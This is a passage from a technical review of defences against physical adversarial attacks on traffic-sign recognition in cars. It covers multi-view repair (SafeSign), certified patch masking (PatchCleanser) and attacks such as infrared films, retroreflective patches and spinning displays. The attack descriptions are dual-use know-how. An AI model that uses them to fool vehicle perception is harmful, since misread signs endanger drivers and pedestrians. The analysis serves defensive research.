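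Cross-view attention then weighs the views against one another. For each view i, the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the query of one view with the keys of all the views:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The weights for each view add up to 1, and the output for view i is Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·vⱼ. The network adds the outputs pixel by pixel to get the repaired sign.

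Suppose a patch of white paint has a brightness of 200 in two views and 86 in a third, where a shadow covers it. The plain average is 162. If the comparison gives the views scores of 2, 2 and 0, their weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the weighted average is 193. The real network applies the weights in the same way, but to learned features instead of brightness values.

The paper doesn't make clear whether a weight applies to a whole view or separately to each part of it. If each view has a single weight, the repair can't combine the first digit from one image with the second from another.

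To train the repair network S, the team minimises

L( f( S(x₁, …, x_R) ), y )

while the recogniser's weights stay fixed. They use as many clean signs as damaged ones, so that S also learns to keep a clean sign readable.

### Results on simulated light attacks

Cao and colleagues tested SafeSign on GTSRB, the Chinese dataset and a Persian one with 16,000 images in 43 classes. The recognisers were the small, old LeNet, the deeper GoogleNet and a one-stage detector they call YOLO5. They generated 3,000 altered images for each of four attacks, which used infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti. The repair network had not trained on any of these attacks.

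On average, the recognisers classified 39.9% of the attacked signs correctly without repair and 94.7% with it. Their average on unattacked signs was 95.8%, and sending those signs through SafeSign changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points.

Accuracy also varied by less than 1.5 points between the four attacks, which is surprising because the only damage in the network's training images was blocks of computed noise. That damage may have been broad enough to cover all four attacks. Or the network may rely mainly on whatever the attacks left intact in at least one view, in which case the type of attack would hardly matter.

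The paper calls one of the tested attacks a shadow in some places and reflected sunlight in another, although a shadow dims the sign and a reflection brightens it. It also doesn't explain how a repaired crop gets back to a one-stage detector, which normally processes the whole frame. SafeSign needs a detector to find and crop the sign first, so it can't help when an attack makes the detector miss the sign.

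The team also removed parts of SafeSign one at a time. The other figures in the table are 94.7% minus the gain they report for each part.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94.7% |
| Without the diversity loss | 78.8% |
| Without the transformed training images | 77.1% |
| Without attention | 74.8% |

Accuracy rose with each additional type of mask. It also rose with the number of views, levelling off near 95% at about six. The team tested two to ten views but not one, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from repairing an image and how much from having several.

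That gap also affects the comparison with adversarial training. When Cao and colleagues trained the recognisers on all four attacks, average accuracy was 13.8 points lower than with SafeSign, or about 81%. But a retrained recogniser reads one image, while SafeSign had several. If a recogniser is right 81% of the time and reads five independently chosen images of the same kind of sign, a majority vote is right with probability

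Σ C(5, k)·0.81ᵏ·0.19⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 3, 4, 5 ≈ 0.95

This matches SafeSign's result. Simple voting might therefore have closed the gap, but the team did not try it.

### Repairing the sign or writing in the answer

The training loss depends only on whether the recogniser names the repaired sign correctly and includes no comparison with the clean original. S could therefore reduce the loss by producing any pattern that the recogniser assigns to the right class, even if that pattern doesn't restore the sign.

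A very simple recogniser shows why. Suppose it gives each class k the score wₖ·x̂, where x̂ is the repaired image and wₖ a fixed template, and turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. The gradient of the classification loss is

∂L/∂x̂ = Σₖ pₖ·wₖ − w_y

Training moves the image in the opposite direction, towards the template of the correct class and away from the others. The clean sign does not appear in the formula. If the loss were the squared pixel difference ‖x̂ − x‖², the gradient would be 2(x̂ − x), which is zero only when the repaired image equals the clean one.

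In the extreme case, SafeSign would be a second recogniser that works out the class from several images and adds a pattern that makes the first recogniser output the same class. Attackers use such patterns to make a network misclassify a readable sign, but the same method can also make it classify an unreadable sign correctly.

Some evidence suggests that SafeSign does more than this. Cao and colleagues compared the recogniser's internal features for clean, damaged and repaired signs. The repaired signs were almost as similar to clean ones as clean signs were to each other. However, they combined the results from all layers. The deeper layers mostly reflect the sign's class, so their features would match whether or not the repair was real. A close match in the first layers, which respond to edges and colours, would be better evidence of a real repair.

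The distinction matters even if the final answer is correct, because a restored sign should be readable to any recogniser, whereas a pattern tuned to one network may be unreadable to another. Training SafeSign with GoogleNet and then using it with LeNet would be a simple test of this. The team describes SafeSign as "plug-and-play" but reports no such test. If SafeSign mostly works as a second recogniser trained on damaged signs, it is a form of adversarial training applied to a new network in front of the old one, and probably shares that approach's weaknesses.

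Training S also requires the recogniser's weights or a close copy, because S learns from errors sent back through the recogniser. SafeSign therefore doesn't solve the problem of closed commercial systems, which Cao and colleagues give as a reason to avoid retraining.

### Six different signs instead of six frames

SafeSign uses several views because a moving car sees the same sign at different moments, in different light and from different angles. But the team picks the paper's R input images at random from all images of one class, so six "views" of a 30 km/h sign normally show six different signs in different streets.

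The task is much easier when the noise is placed at random in each image. Suppose each of six images has noise in one randomly chosen quarter. The chance that the same quarter is damaged in all six is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. So in nearly every set, each part of the sign is clean in at least one image, and the network can learn to find it there. A sticker on a real sign covers the same part in every frame, so no frame shows that part clean.

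Training on random sets also teaches the network that content shared by all the images is almost always part of the genuine sign, because the damage differs from image to image. That doesn't hold on the road, where the sticker is in every frame. A network that relies on what the views have in common would therefore treat the sticker as part of the sign.

The choice of images may explain why there is no comparison with a clean original. The six photographs show six different signs and differ in background, angle and lighting, so they have no single original. With six frames of one sign, the clean version of the latest frame would be an obvious choice for that comparison.

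The training images in GTSRB come in series of about 30, each following one sign as a car approaches. The team could have run a better test by taking its views from a single series and drawing the same alteration onto the sign in each frame, adjusted for distance and angle. Until someone does this, the result that six views are enough applies to random images of a class and gives little evidence of how many frames a car would need.

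### What real frames would add

Successive frames are almost copies of one another, so they differ less than photographs of different signs. At 20 frames a second, six frames span a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres. A sign that is 32 pixels wide in the first frame, from 30 metres away, is about 36 pixels wide in the last.

Nearly identical frames still help against random defects. Averaging six aligned frames cuts sensor noise to about 41% of its original strength, and if a bump in the road blurs one frame, the frames next to it may be sharp. Frames taken further apart contribute more, but the latest frame always shows the sign at its largest, so earlier ones mainly help if the latest is damaged.

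The program also has to identify which crops show the same sign, which ordinary object tracking can do. Wang and colleagues write that tracking typically keeps a record of an object for up to three seconds, which is more than enough for six frames.

The benefit against an attack depends on whether the alteration changes during the approach:

- A reflection moves across the sign as the car moves, so it may cover different markings in different frames.
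- A flickering or rotating light source can leave some frames less affected than others.
- If an attacker switches on a lamp only when a particular car comes close, the earlier frames show the normal sign.
- A steady projector lights the same part of the sign throughout.
- A shadow stays almost still, because the sun's direction changes by only about 0.01 degrees in three seconds.
- A sticker doesn't move at all.

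Under steady light or shadow, a program might repair the sign from a single frame, and more frames would reduce the noise in what remains of the image. But more frames don't help to identify a digit under an opaque sticker, even if the program combines them using attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so if the altered area has a brightness of 86 in every frame, its weighted average is also 86.

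A sticker next to the digits leaves them visible. To ignore it, the network would have to recognise from the sticker's appearance that it isn't part of the sign, as a program working on one image does. The differences between views would help little.

### When most frames show the same error

Road tests suggest that a recogniser that misreads one frame of a sign often misreads the others too. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which shares two authors with SafeSign, describes an attack with ink that is hard to see until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. The researchers painted real signs, drove past them on a closed road in a Tesla Model Y and ran their own recognisers on video recorded at 30 frames a second. In dim light of 200 lux, four recognisers misread 98.9–100% of frames. At 3,000 lux, they still misread 75–84%.

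With a 75% error rate, a majority vote over six frames would be right only about 4% of the time, even if the errors were independent. At 15 km/h, the fastest speed tested, the recognisers misread 83–97% of the frames. These figures come from reading each frame separately, so a network that combines the images before reading them might do better. None of the five defences the researchers tried combined frames.

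MohajerAnsari and colleagues saw something similar in their four photographs of printed bars on a sign. The ordinary recognisers made errors at several distances, so moving closer did not reliably remove the effect.

Face recognition provides the clearest measurement of what extra views add. In *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), a simulated camera moves around a three-dimensional face, and a network combines up to four views. The face wears an adversarial patch meant to make the recogniser mistake one person for another. Three of the four attacks tested were not designed for a moving camera. The fourth, 3DAdv, computed a patch that keeps working when the viewpoint shifts by up to 15 degrees. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

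| Way of combining views | Three ordinary attacks | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Random views, simple ensemble | 4–8% | 77% |
| Random views, learned combination | 18–22% | 31% |
| Chosen views, learned combination, trained with patches | 3–5% | 7% |

Without a defence, nearly all the ordinary attacks succeeded. Simply combining several views stopped most of them, because those patches worked only from certain angles. But it did little against a patch designed to work from changing viewpoints. This second result is the relevant one for traffic signs, because RP2 stickers are also designed to work from changing viewpoints.

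Learning how to combine the views cut 3DAdv's success from 77% to 31%, so a network can use several views better than a simple ensemble does, even when they all contain the same patch. Against the ordinary attacks, the learned combination did worse than the ensemble. Results were best when the network also chose where the camera moved next and was trained with patches of random noise. The face recogniser's weights stayed frozen, but the new network combined the recogniser's internal features and replaced its final decision, so this method does not repair the image.

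A car has far less freedom to choose its views. If a sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the car sees it at an angle of about 3 degrees from 50 metres away and 17 degrees from 10 metres. Between those distances, the viewpoint changes by only about 13 degrees, which is less than 3DAdv's patch can tolerate. A car that has to stay in its lane probably can't reach the 7% in the last row.

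*Embodied Active Defense* also reports an adaptive attack, which succeeded 8.3% of the time against the full system. Computing exact gradients through all the camera movements needed too much memory, so the attack used an average over possible movements. The tests of diffusion models showed that such approximations can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### Attacking SafeSign itself

Cao and colleagues report no adaptive attack on SafeSign. It would be easy to set up, because the repair network consists of ordinary layers that pass gradients through. An attacker would look for one alteration δ that works in all the views at once:

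max over δ of E[ L( f( S( x₁ + T₁(δ), …, x_R + T_R(δ) ) ), y ) ]

This is RP2's average over views, with Tᵢ fitting the alteration to view i and a repair network added.

SafeSign's formulas train the U-Net to compute noise that makes the recogniser f fail. They train it only against f, so the repair network S never trains on noise designed to get past it. SafeSign already includes most of the tools needed to fix this. Placing S between the U-Net and f would train the U-Net to produce noise that survives the repair. The defender could then train S on this stronger noise, much as Liu and colleagues did with their patch finder.

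An attacker without SafeSign's weights would have to train a copy and hope that an attack designed on the copy also works on the original. No one has measured how well that works. The paper tests all four attacks only in simulation, without real light on a real sign. The simulations leave out the camera's automatic exposure, which can change the brightness of the whole image when a bright spot appears.

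The paper gives no run time either, but SafeSign is probably much faster than the diffusion methods, because its input of six 64 × 64 colour images contains only 73,728 numbers. Collecting the first six frames takes a quarter of a second, after which each new frame can replace the oldest. Cao and colleagues give cars' limited computing power as a reason to use as few views as possible. They expect to need a deeper network for signs from more countries, and suggest running only part of it for each input to save time.

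### Later work

Cao and colleagues have not updated the paper since posting it in September 2024, and no independent team appears to have repeated the tests. MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not include SafeSign when they compared nine defences on traffic signs in 2026.

The closest follow-up, *Shield-U* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), shares two authors with SafeSign but addresses patches attached to the sign instead of projected light. It again trains one network to generate damage and an attention-based network to repair it, and reports an average accuracy gain of 50.4%. That is close to SafeSign's gain, although opaque patches should be harder to repair than light. This could be because the approach works for both kinds of attack, or because both papers' tests left enough of the sign visible for the network to identify the class.

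*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends the face-recognition method by planning over several camera movements. It rewards movements that lower both prediction error and remaining uncertainty over the whole sequence. This is more useful for a robot that can walk around an object than for a car that passes a sign once.

Several views can also help detect an attack without repairing the image. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector for self-driving systems with three overlapping cameras. It takes images from two successive moments and learns what normally stays consistent between the cameras and over time. An attack that disturbs one camera, or appears suddenly, breaks this pattern. A lamp that switches on as the car approaches might also break it, because a traffic sign doesn't normally change its appearance within a fraction of a second. The detector would probably miss a sticker, which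 looks the same to every camera at both moments.

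## Masking parts of the sign and voting, with a proof

A repair that does well in tests can still fail later, as Local Gradients Smoothing did against adaptive attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence that works with any frozen recogniser. It hides one part of the image after another, runs the recogniser each time and compares the results. It doesn't need the recogniser's weights or a trained repair module, and unlike the programs that paint over a patch, it doesn't have to find the patch first.

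### One mask that must cover the patch

The proof assumes a single square patch, at most p pixels wide, with any content and in any position. The defender has to choose p in advance. A mask is a larger square of m × m pixels that the program blanks out. If the masks form a grid with steps of s pixels, every possible patch fits inside at least one of them as long as

m = p + s − 1

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied this to GTSRB signs of 32 × 32 pixels. Their patch is 5 pixels wide and covers 2.4% of the image, and a step of 5 gives masks of 9 × 9 pixels. Along each side, the masks start at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23; the last is moved back to end at the image's edge. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks.

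A 5-pixel patch that starts at pixel 4 ends at pixel 8, where the first mask ends, and one that starts at pixel 5 falls inside the second mask. A 6-pixel patch could run from pixel 4 to pixel 9 and fit inside neither mask, so the guarantee fails if the defender underestimates the patch by even one pixel.

For most patch positions, only one of the 36 masks covers the whole patch. In the worst case, the recogniser gives the attacker's answer under the other 35, and a simple majority vote would lose by 35 to 1. PatchCleanser therefore uses a different rule:

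1. The program reads the sign under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they differ, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the answer stays the same under all the second masks, the program returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, the program returns the majority answer.

Suppose a patch beside the digits makes the recogniser read a 30 km/h sign as 80. Of the 36 masks, the one covering the patch gives 30 and the other 35 give 80. With the patch covered, a second mask only hides another part of a clean sign. If the recogniser still reads 30 with every second mask, the program returns 30. An attacker might also design the patch so that some other mask gives 50. That mask leaves the patch visible, so adding the mask that covers the patch changes the answer to 30, and the program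 rejects 50.

### Why the proof holds

Certification is a separate calculation on a clean image x whose correct class y is known. It checks whether the recogniser f gives the right answer under every pair of masks:

f(x·mᵢ·mⱼ) = y for all i and j

Here mᵢ is zero inside the masked square and one elsewhere. There are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks. The 36 cases where i equals j are single masks, bringing the total to 666. If all 666 answers are right, no patch within the size limit can make PatchCleanser misread that sign.

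The proof rests on the fact that the covering mask removes every pixel the attacker controls. The attacked image x′ and the clean image x then become identical: x′·m = x·m. Suppose all 666 answers are right and the program still returns a wrong one. It would have to do so in one of the three steps:

- In step 1, all 36 masks would have to give the same wrong answer, but the covering mask gives the right one.
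- In step 2, a wrong minority answer would have to stay the same under every second mask. One of those masks covers the patch and leaves a clean sign under two masks, which the recogniser reads correctly.
- In step 3, the majority would have to be wrong. The covering mask's right answer would then be in the minority, and since it stays right under every second mask, step 2 would already have returned it.

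This argument holds no matter how the attacker computed the patch, so it also covers adaptive attacks. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that pass the check, is therefore a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. PatchCleanser classified 77.2% of them correctly under one attack and 69.9% under a longer one that tried more patch positions. Its certified accuracy was 63.6%, so a stronger attack could lower the result further, but not below 63.6%.

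The certificate describes performance on a test set. A car can't run the check on the road because it has neither a clean image of the sign nor its correct label. *MRCert* (2026) attempts to certify images that already carry a patch, after the system is deployed.

### Why ordinary sign recognisers fail the check

Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with two recognisers. They trained a small convolutional network with 0.73 million parameters from scratch on crops of 32 × 32 pixels. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, on crops of 128 × 128 pixels. For the larger crops, they used patches of 20 pixels and masks of 38, again in a grid of 36.

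They trained each network twice, once normally and once on masked signs, and tested all four versions on the same 2,000 images from the GTSRB test set. They attacked each image with its own patch, computed in 100 steps and placed at random. The table gives percentages of the test images, and "PC" stands for PatchCleanser.

| Recogniser and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with PC | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with PC |
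|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, masked signs | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, almost no signs pass. The small network misclassified about 3% of images with a mask at the edge, but 50–59% with each of the four masks over the centre, which hide the digits or the pictogram. An image fails if even one of the 666 predictions is wrong. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test passed.

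PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on patched signs by 3.3 points for the small network and 2.0 for the ResNet-50. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to errors on masked images. Such errors can reach the output through the second step of the rule. On a clean 30 sign, a central mask may hide the 3 and make the recogniser output 80. Adding a second mask can't uncover the 3, so the output may stay 80 wherever that mask is placed. The program then returns 80, although the other 35 first masks gave 30.

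### Training on masked signs

The remedy in the study is to train the recogniser on images under random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks:

min over θ of E[ L( f(x·mᵢ·mⱼ; θ), y ) ]

θ stands for the recogniser's weights and L for the classification loss. The program draws the second mask evenly from all 36. Half the time, it draws the first from the 16 masks in the middle of the grid, so each of these comes up about three times as often as a mask at the edge. Every training image carries masks, but none carries an attack. The proof makes no assumption about how the recogniser was trained, so it remains valid.

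Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The team trained each version only once, and the sample of 2,000 images gives a margin of about 2 points, but gains of more than 50 points are far too large to be chance. It is less clear how much the training helps with speed limits, because the other signs make up 67% of the test images and could account for the whole 60%. But Saxena and colleagues report that the training removed the failures under central masks, so some speed-limit signs probably pass now.

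Training can't help when the masks hide everything that distinguishes two signs. Two neighbouring masks at the centre of a 32-pixel crop cover an area 14 pixels wide and 9 high, roughly the size of the digits. If a 30 and a 50 look identical with those masks applied, the recogniser gives the same answer for both, and at most one can pass the check.

The results under actual patches are less impressive than the certificates. The retrained ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser was 9.1 points more accurate on patched signs than an ordinary ResNet-50 without a defence, but 5.5 points less accurate on clean ones. Average accuracy would therefore improve only if more than about 38% of signs carried such a patch. A stronger attack would change this balance, because the undefended network has no guaranteed minimum accuracy.

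The attack was fairly weak. It targeted the undefended recogniser without accounting for PatchCleanser, and it placed its patches at random, which helped the defender. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) found that patches on GTSRB signs work significantly better when the attacker also optimises their position. The 85.7% is therefore best read as an upper estimate, and 60.0% is the proven minimum for these 2,000 images. All the patches were digital.

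PatchCleanser can run in front of a closed recogniser without training anything, which few other methods in this field can do. Without retraining, however, it loses nearly all of its certified robustness on traffic signs, and the proof is of little use if 95% of signs fail the check.

This was already visible in the original results. Xiang and colleagues normally fine-tuned their recognisers with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. Cutout raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3% on the house numbers in SVHN, but a vision transformer's only from 59.4% to 62.1% on ImageNet. The gain may be larger on SVHN because a digit has only a few strokes, while an animal in a photograph has many recognisable parts. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) also changed the classifier's training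 to improve PatchCleanser's results.

Some suppliers may already train their recognisers on partly hidden signs, for instance to cope with snow or branches. PatchCleanser might certify many more signs with such a recogniser, without changing the recogniser's weights. Training on masked signs is simpler than adversarial training because it doesn't require generating attacks, but the supplier still has to test and approve a new recogniser.

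### Attacks outside the certificate

The equation x′·m = x·m holds only if one mask covers everything the attacker has changed. No single mask can cover light projected over the whole sign or a shadow larger than the mask. All 36 answers may then agree on the wrong class, and the program returns it in the first step. The proof allows any content inside the patch, so a small spot of light counts as a patch if it changes nothing outside a 5-pixel square. However, the spot may cause the camera's automatic exposure to change pixels outside that square.

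Many stickers are also too wide or too long for the proof to cover. The smallest patch in the REAP benchmark is 10 inches wide. On a stop sign that is 75 centimetres wide and spans 26 pixels of the crop, it would be about 9 pixels wide, nearly twice the certified width. A 2 × 12 pixel strip of tape has a smaller area than the certified square but is too long for any of the masks.

The defender can add masks of other shapes. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues used six mask shapes to cover any rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. Certified accuracy fell to 49.8%, from 68.2% when they considered only square patches.

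Several stickers, such as those RP2 produces, are harder still to defend against. For two patches, the program has to apply masks in pairs instead of one at a time, and the check has to cover every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations instead of 666, and four masks can hide almost a third of the crop. In the ImageNet test, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%.

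### Faster checks, alarms and detectors

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, reduce the computing cost by moving the masks inside the network. In an ordinary network, a patch can affect every intermediate value. PatchCURE restricts the early layers so that each value depends only on a small region of the image. The number of values a patch can affect in each direction is then at most

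⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where r is the width of the region and s the distance between neighbouring regions. A 32-pixel patch with regions 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart affects at most 8 values in each direction. The program runs the early layers once, masks their output and repeats only the later layers.

On ImageNet, the fastest version of PatchCURE processed 189.9 images a second, compared with 2.1 for PatchCleanser and 191.7 for an undefended transformer. Its certified accuracy was 44.2%, against 61.1% for PatchCleanser. But PatchCURE requires rebuilding and retraining the network, so it can't be used with a frozen recogniser.

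*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the masks on the image but skips the second round. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them cover any patch. If the answers differ and one class appears exactly k times, the program returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's on general image datasets. However, the rule as described seems to leave a gap. If one additional mask gives the right answer, the right class appears k + 1 times, and the program may return a majority answer that the patch controls.

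It is easier to certify that a method will detect an attack than that it will recover the correct answer. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) accepts a reading only if the recogniser gives the same answer without a mask and with each mask in turn, and otherwise raises an alarm. Using a transformer fine-tuned on partly hidden GTSRB signs, it certified 83.7% of images against patches covering 2% of the area. Two older methods that try to recover the correct answer certified 16.0% and 33.6%.

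These certificates guarantee only that an attack either fails or raises an alarm, so an attacker can still stop the car from reading the sign. Clean signs can also set off the alarm. The transformer named 99.9% of them correctly without masks, so nearly all of the 16% that failed the check would have to be false alarms. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the recogniser misreads or that produce different answers under different masks.

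PatchCleanser's certificate also applies only after the image has been cropped to the sign, and a patch may shift the detector's box or make the detector miss the sign. ObjectSeeker extends certification to detectors. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the defender must specify the number and size of the patches in advance, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with their number. In that comparison, two uncertified defences, PAD and NutNet, outperformed the certified ones against T-SEA, a published attack, but they offer no guarantee against a different attack.

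## Which attacks image repair can and cannot reach

A repair program works only from what the camera recorded. If two scenes produce the same image x, the program produces the same repaired image R(x) for both, and the recogniser gives the same answer f(R(x)). If the correct answers differ, the system gets at least one of the scenes wrong, regardless of the program's size or training data.

Real images are noisy, so two scenes rarely match pixel for pixel. What matters then is how far their possible images overlap. If both scenes are equally common, no program can be right more often than

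½·(1 + D)

Here D is the total variation distance between the two sets of images, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. At D = 0.2 the ceiling is 60%, only slightly better than a coin toss. Processing cannot raise D, because R receives only the image. Training on which signs are common can help R guess, for example, a digit hidden under a sticker, but the result is still a guess. With several frames, x is the whole series, and a symbol that no frame recorded is still missing.

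A rough test of whether image repair could work against an attack is whether a person can read the sign in the camera image. If they can, the information has survived and some program could in principle recover it, though existing programs may still fail. The person has to look at the camera image rather than the sign itself, because an infrared attack leaves the sign looking normal to the eye.

### Patches that blend in, leaves and worn paint

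In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues put their patch on the sign's border and leave the symbol uncovered, because drivers look at the symbol. A segmentation model traces the sign's outline. A U-Net then generates a pattern for a strip along that outline, and its training loss keeps the strip's colour, texture and frequencies close to the sign's. The attack succeeded in up to 90% of cases, and the team also tested printed versions from several distances and angles.

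A patch shaped as a strip around the sign undermines most of the repair methods, although it leaves every digit visible and should be an easy case by the limiting argument. Local Gradients Smoothing detects texture that stands out, and this patch is trained to avoid standing out. Chen and Wei's patch finder is much less effective on unfamiliar shapes. PatchCleanser needs one mask that covers the whole patch, but the strip touches all four sides of the crop, so a rectangular mask would have to cover the entire crop.

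A program could skip the search and replace the outer ring of every sign. On a round sign 32 pixels wide, a ring 3 pixels thick makes up 34% of the area but contains no digits. The program would have to infer the correct border from the symbol, which is possible for many signs. It would also alter every clean sign, which might cause the recogniser to misread some of them.

An attacker can use a fallen leaf as an opaque patch by sticking it to a wet sign. The leaf needs no printing, has natural texture and an irregular outline, and lets the attacker deny having put it there. A patch finder trained on leaves could remove the leaf if it lies beside the digits, but no program can restore a digit that distinguishes two signs if the leaf covers it.

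A sign loses information gradually as its paint wears. Suppose a faded digit stroke covers 20 pixels and the camera noise has a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels. Averaging over the stroke cuts the noise to about 1.1 levels. If the stroke is still 10 levels darker than its background, that difference is nine times the noise, and stretching the contrast can make the stroke readable. If it is only 1 level darker, it is lost in the noise. Averaging six frames would lower the noise to about 0.5 levels, which might just make the stroke visible again. This is one of the few cases where additional frames recover something a single frame doesn't show.

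### Infrared film and spinning displays

Zimmer and colleagues shine an infrared flashlight at the sign through a transparent film printed with small opaque squares. The camera records a colour shift, strongest in red, wherever the squares don't block the light. The attacker chooses the squares by querying the recogniser for its confidence scores. Outdoors, 8 to 10 of 10 patterns worked, depending on the scenario. From a car moving at 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 84–98% of frames.

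The flashlight adds light, so the markings remain in the image as long as the sensor doesn't saturate. The team tried two smoothing filters and adversarial training against the strongest digital version of the attack, which simulates ambient light of only 10 lux.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Non-local smoothing | 95.4% | 67.7% |
| Median filter | 96.6% | 61.8% |
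| Adversarial training | 98.7% | 62.9% |

The median filter stopped about as many attacks as retraining did, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2 points, while retraining lowered it by almost nothing. The same filter did much worse against stickers and shadows in the Clemson tests. The size of the squares in this attack may explain the difference. The attack divides the image into a grid of up to 32 × 32 squares, so on a crop 32 pixels wide a square can be as small as one pixel, and a median filter removes isolated pixels. An attacker could respond with larger clusters. The search requires only confidence scores, so it would run just as well with the filter in place.

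The retraining result may understate how well retraining can work. For adversarial training, the paper cites the original 2014 method, which uses faint digital noise. If the team trained the network on such noise, its training data included no infrared patterns.

Additional frames help little. In one video, the recogniser output the attacker's answer in 162 of 163 frames. Zimmer and colleagues also rule out PatchCleanser, because the pattern covers the whole sign.

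Their own software defence detects the attack without repairing the image. It uses Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, to count the separate shapes on the sign, and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. On still photographs, with a threshold of 22 shapes, it missed about 2% of attacks and raised no false alarms. On images from a moving car, the best threshold was 9, and it missed 25.3% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.4% of clean images. The thresholds probably differ so much because distant signs are small and show fewer shapes. The team chose each threshold using the same images it reports results on, so a car with one fixed threshold would do worse.

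The spinning infrared display of Kühr and colleagues is harder to undo. Its centre is so bright that red, green and blue all reach their maximum value, which erases whatever was behind it from the image. On a sign 60 centimetres across, their 30-centimetre display covers a quarter of the surface and their 10-centimetre display about 3%, so whether the image can be repaired depends on where the attacker mounts the display. The attack also needs dim light, because the camera's exposure must last at least one rotation to capture the full pattern.

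Distance also affects how often the attack works. In front of a 30 km/h sign, the 10-centimetre display fooled two networks in at most 4.5% of frames at 5 metres but in 98–100% at 10 metres. If a car keeps its first reading of a sign, the repair has to work on the distant frames, where the sign spans fewer pixels and the glare covers a larger share of them.

The glare leaves a color pattern around the saturated area that a repair program could use. The tested sensor recorded more very bright red and blue pixels there than green ones. A detector using this pattern flagged between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the display and the lighting, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images. The detector already outlines the saturated area, so it could supply the mask for an inpainting program, but nobody has tested that combination. The pattern is specific to the sensor,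 so a supplier would have to measure it again for each camera.

### Patches that appear in the headlights

Retroreflective sheeting sends light back to its source, which is why road signs shine at night. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that sticks pieces of this sheeting onto signs, matching the colour of the surface underneath. The pieces are hard to notice by day, but at night they reflect light back to a car when its headlights hit them. In a survey with 37 valid responses, people rated the altered signs (2.04) almost as natural as unaltered ones (1.81), on a scale where 5 is the least natural.

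The team drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note past a Japanese 30 km/h sign at only 5 km/h, 20 times each with the patch and 20 times without. The patch cut the Toyota's recognition rate from 95% to 40% and the Nissan's from 90% to 25%. The paper gives the attack's success rates as 60% and 75%, but these include misses that also happen without the patch, so the patch itself accounts for 55 and 65 percentage points. Even so, it did far better than the stickers tested by Wang and colleagues, none of which worked on speed-limit signs.

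White retroreflective patches go on the white parts of the sign, so they don't cover the digits. Unless the glare spreads, the image still contains everything needed to read the number, and a program that found the glare could paint over it in ordinary white. The program couldn't simply flag every bright area, because the sign's own surface is retroreflective too. Combining frames would help little, because the patches shine in every frame where the headlights reach them.

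PatchCleanser is the only image-side defence that Tsuruoka and colleagues tried. It failed against the patches and substantially lowered accuracy on unaltered signs. They blame the masks, which hide information needed to recognise the sign, as Saxena and colleagues also found. Larger patches make this worse because they need larger masks. The patches for speed-limit signs took up 6.25% of the box around the sign, so a square one would be 8 pixels wide on a 32-pixel crop, compared with the 5 pixels that Saxena and colleagues certified. If the masks move in steps of 5 pixels, they must be 12 pixels wide to cover such a patch, and two of them side by side could hide most of the number. The patches for stop signs were two to three times larger.

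When the team split a patch of 6.25% into two pieces of half the size, the attack's success rate against a stop-sign recogniser fell from 70% to 5%. The most effective small attack is therefore a single patch, which favours the defender because many patch finders are designed to find just one. No one has run such a finder on these photographs. The team's own remedy, a pair of polarising filters, requires new hardware.

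### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Many cameras expose an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to see can brighten some rows and leave others dark. If a camera reads 1,080 rows in a thirtieth of a second, each row takes about 31 microseconds. A lamp that switches on and off 1,000 times a second stays on for half a millisecond at a time, or about 16 rows. A sign 32 rows high would show one bright stripe and one dark one. The stripes blur together unless the exposure of each row is short.

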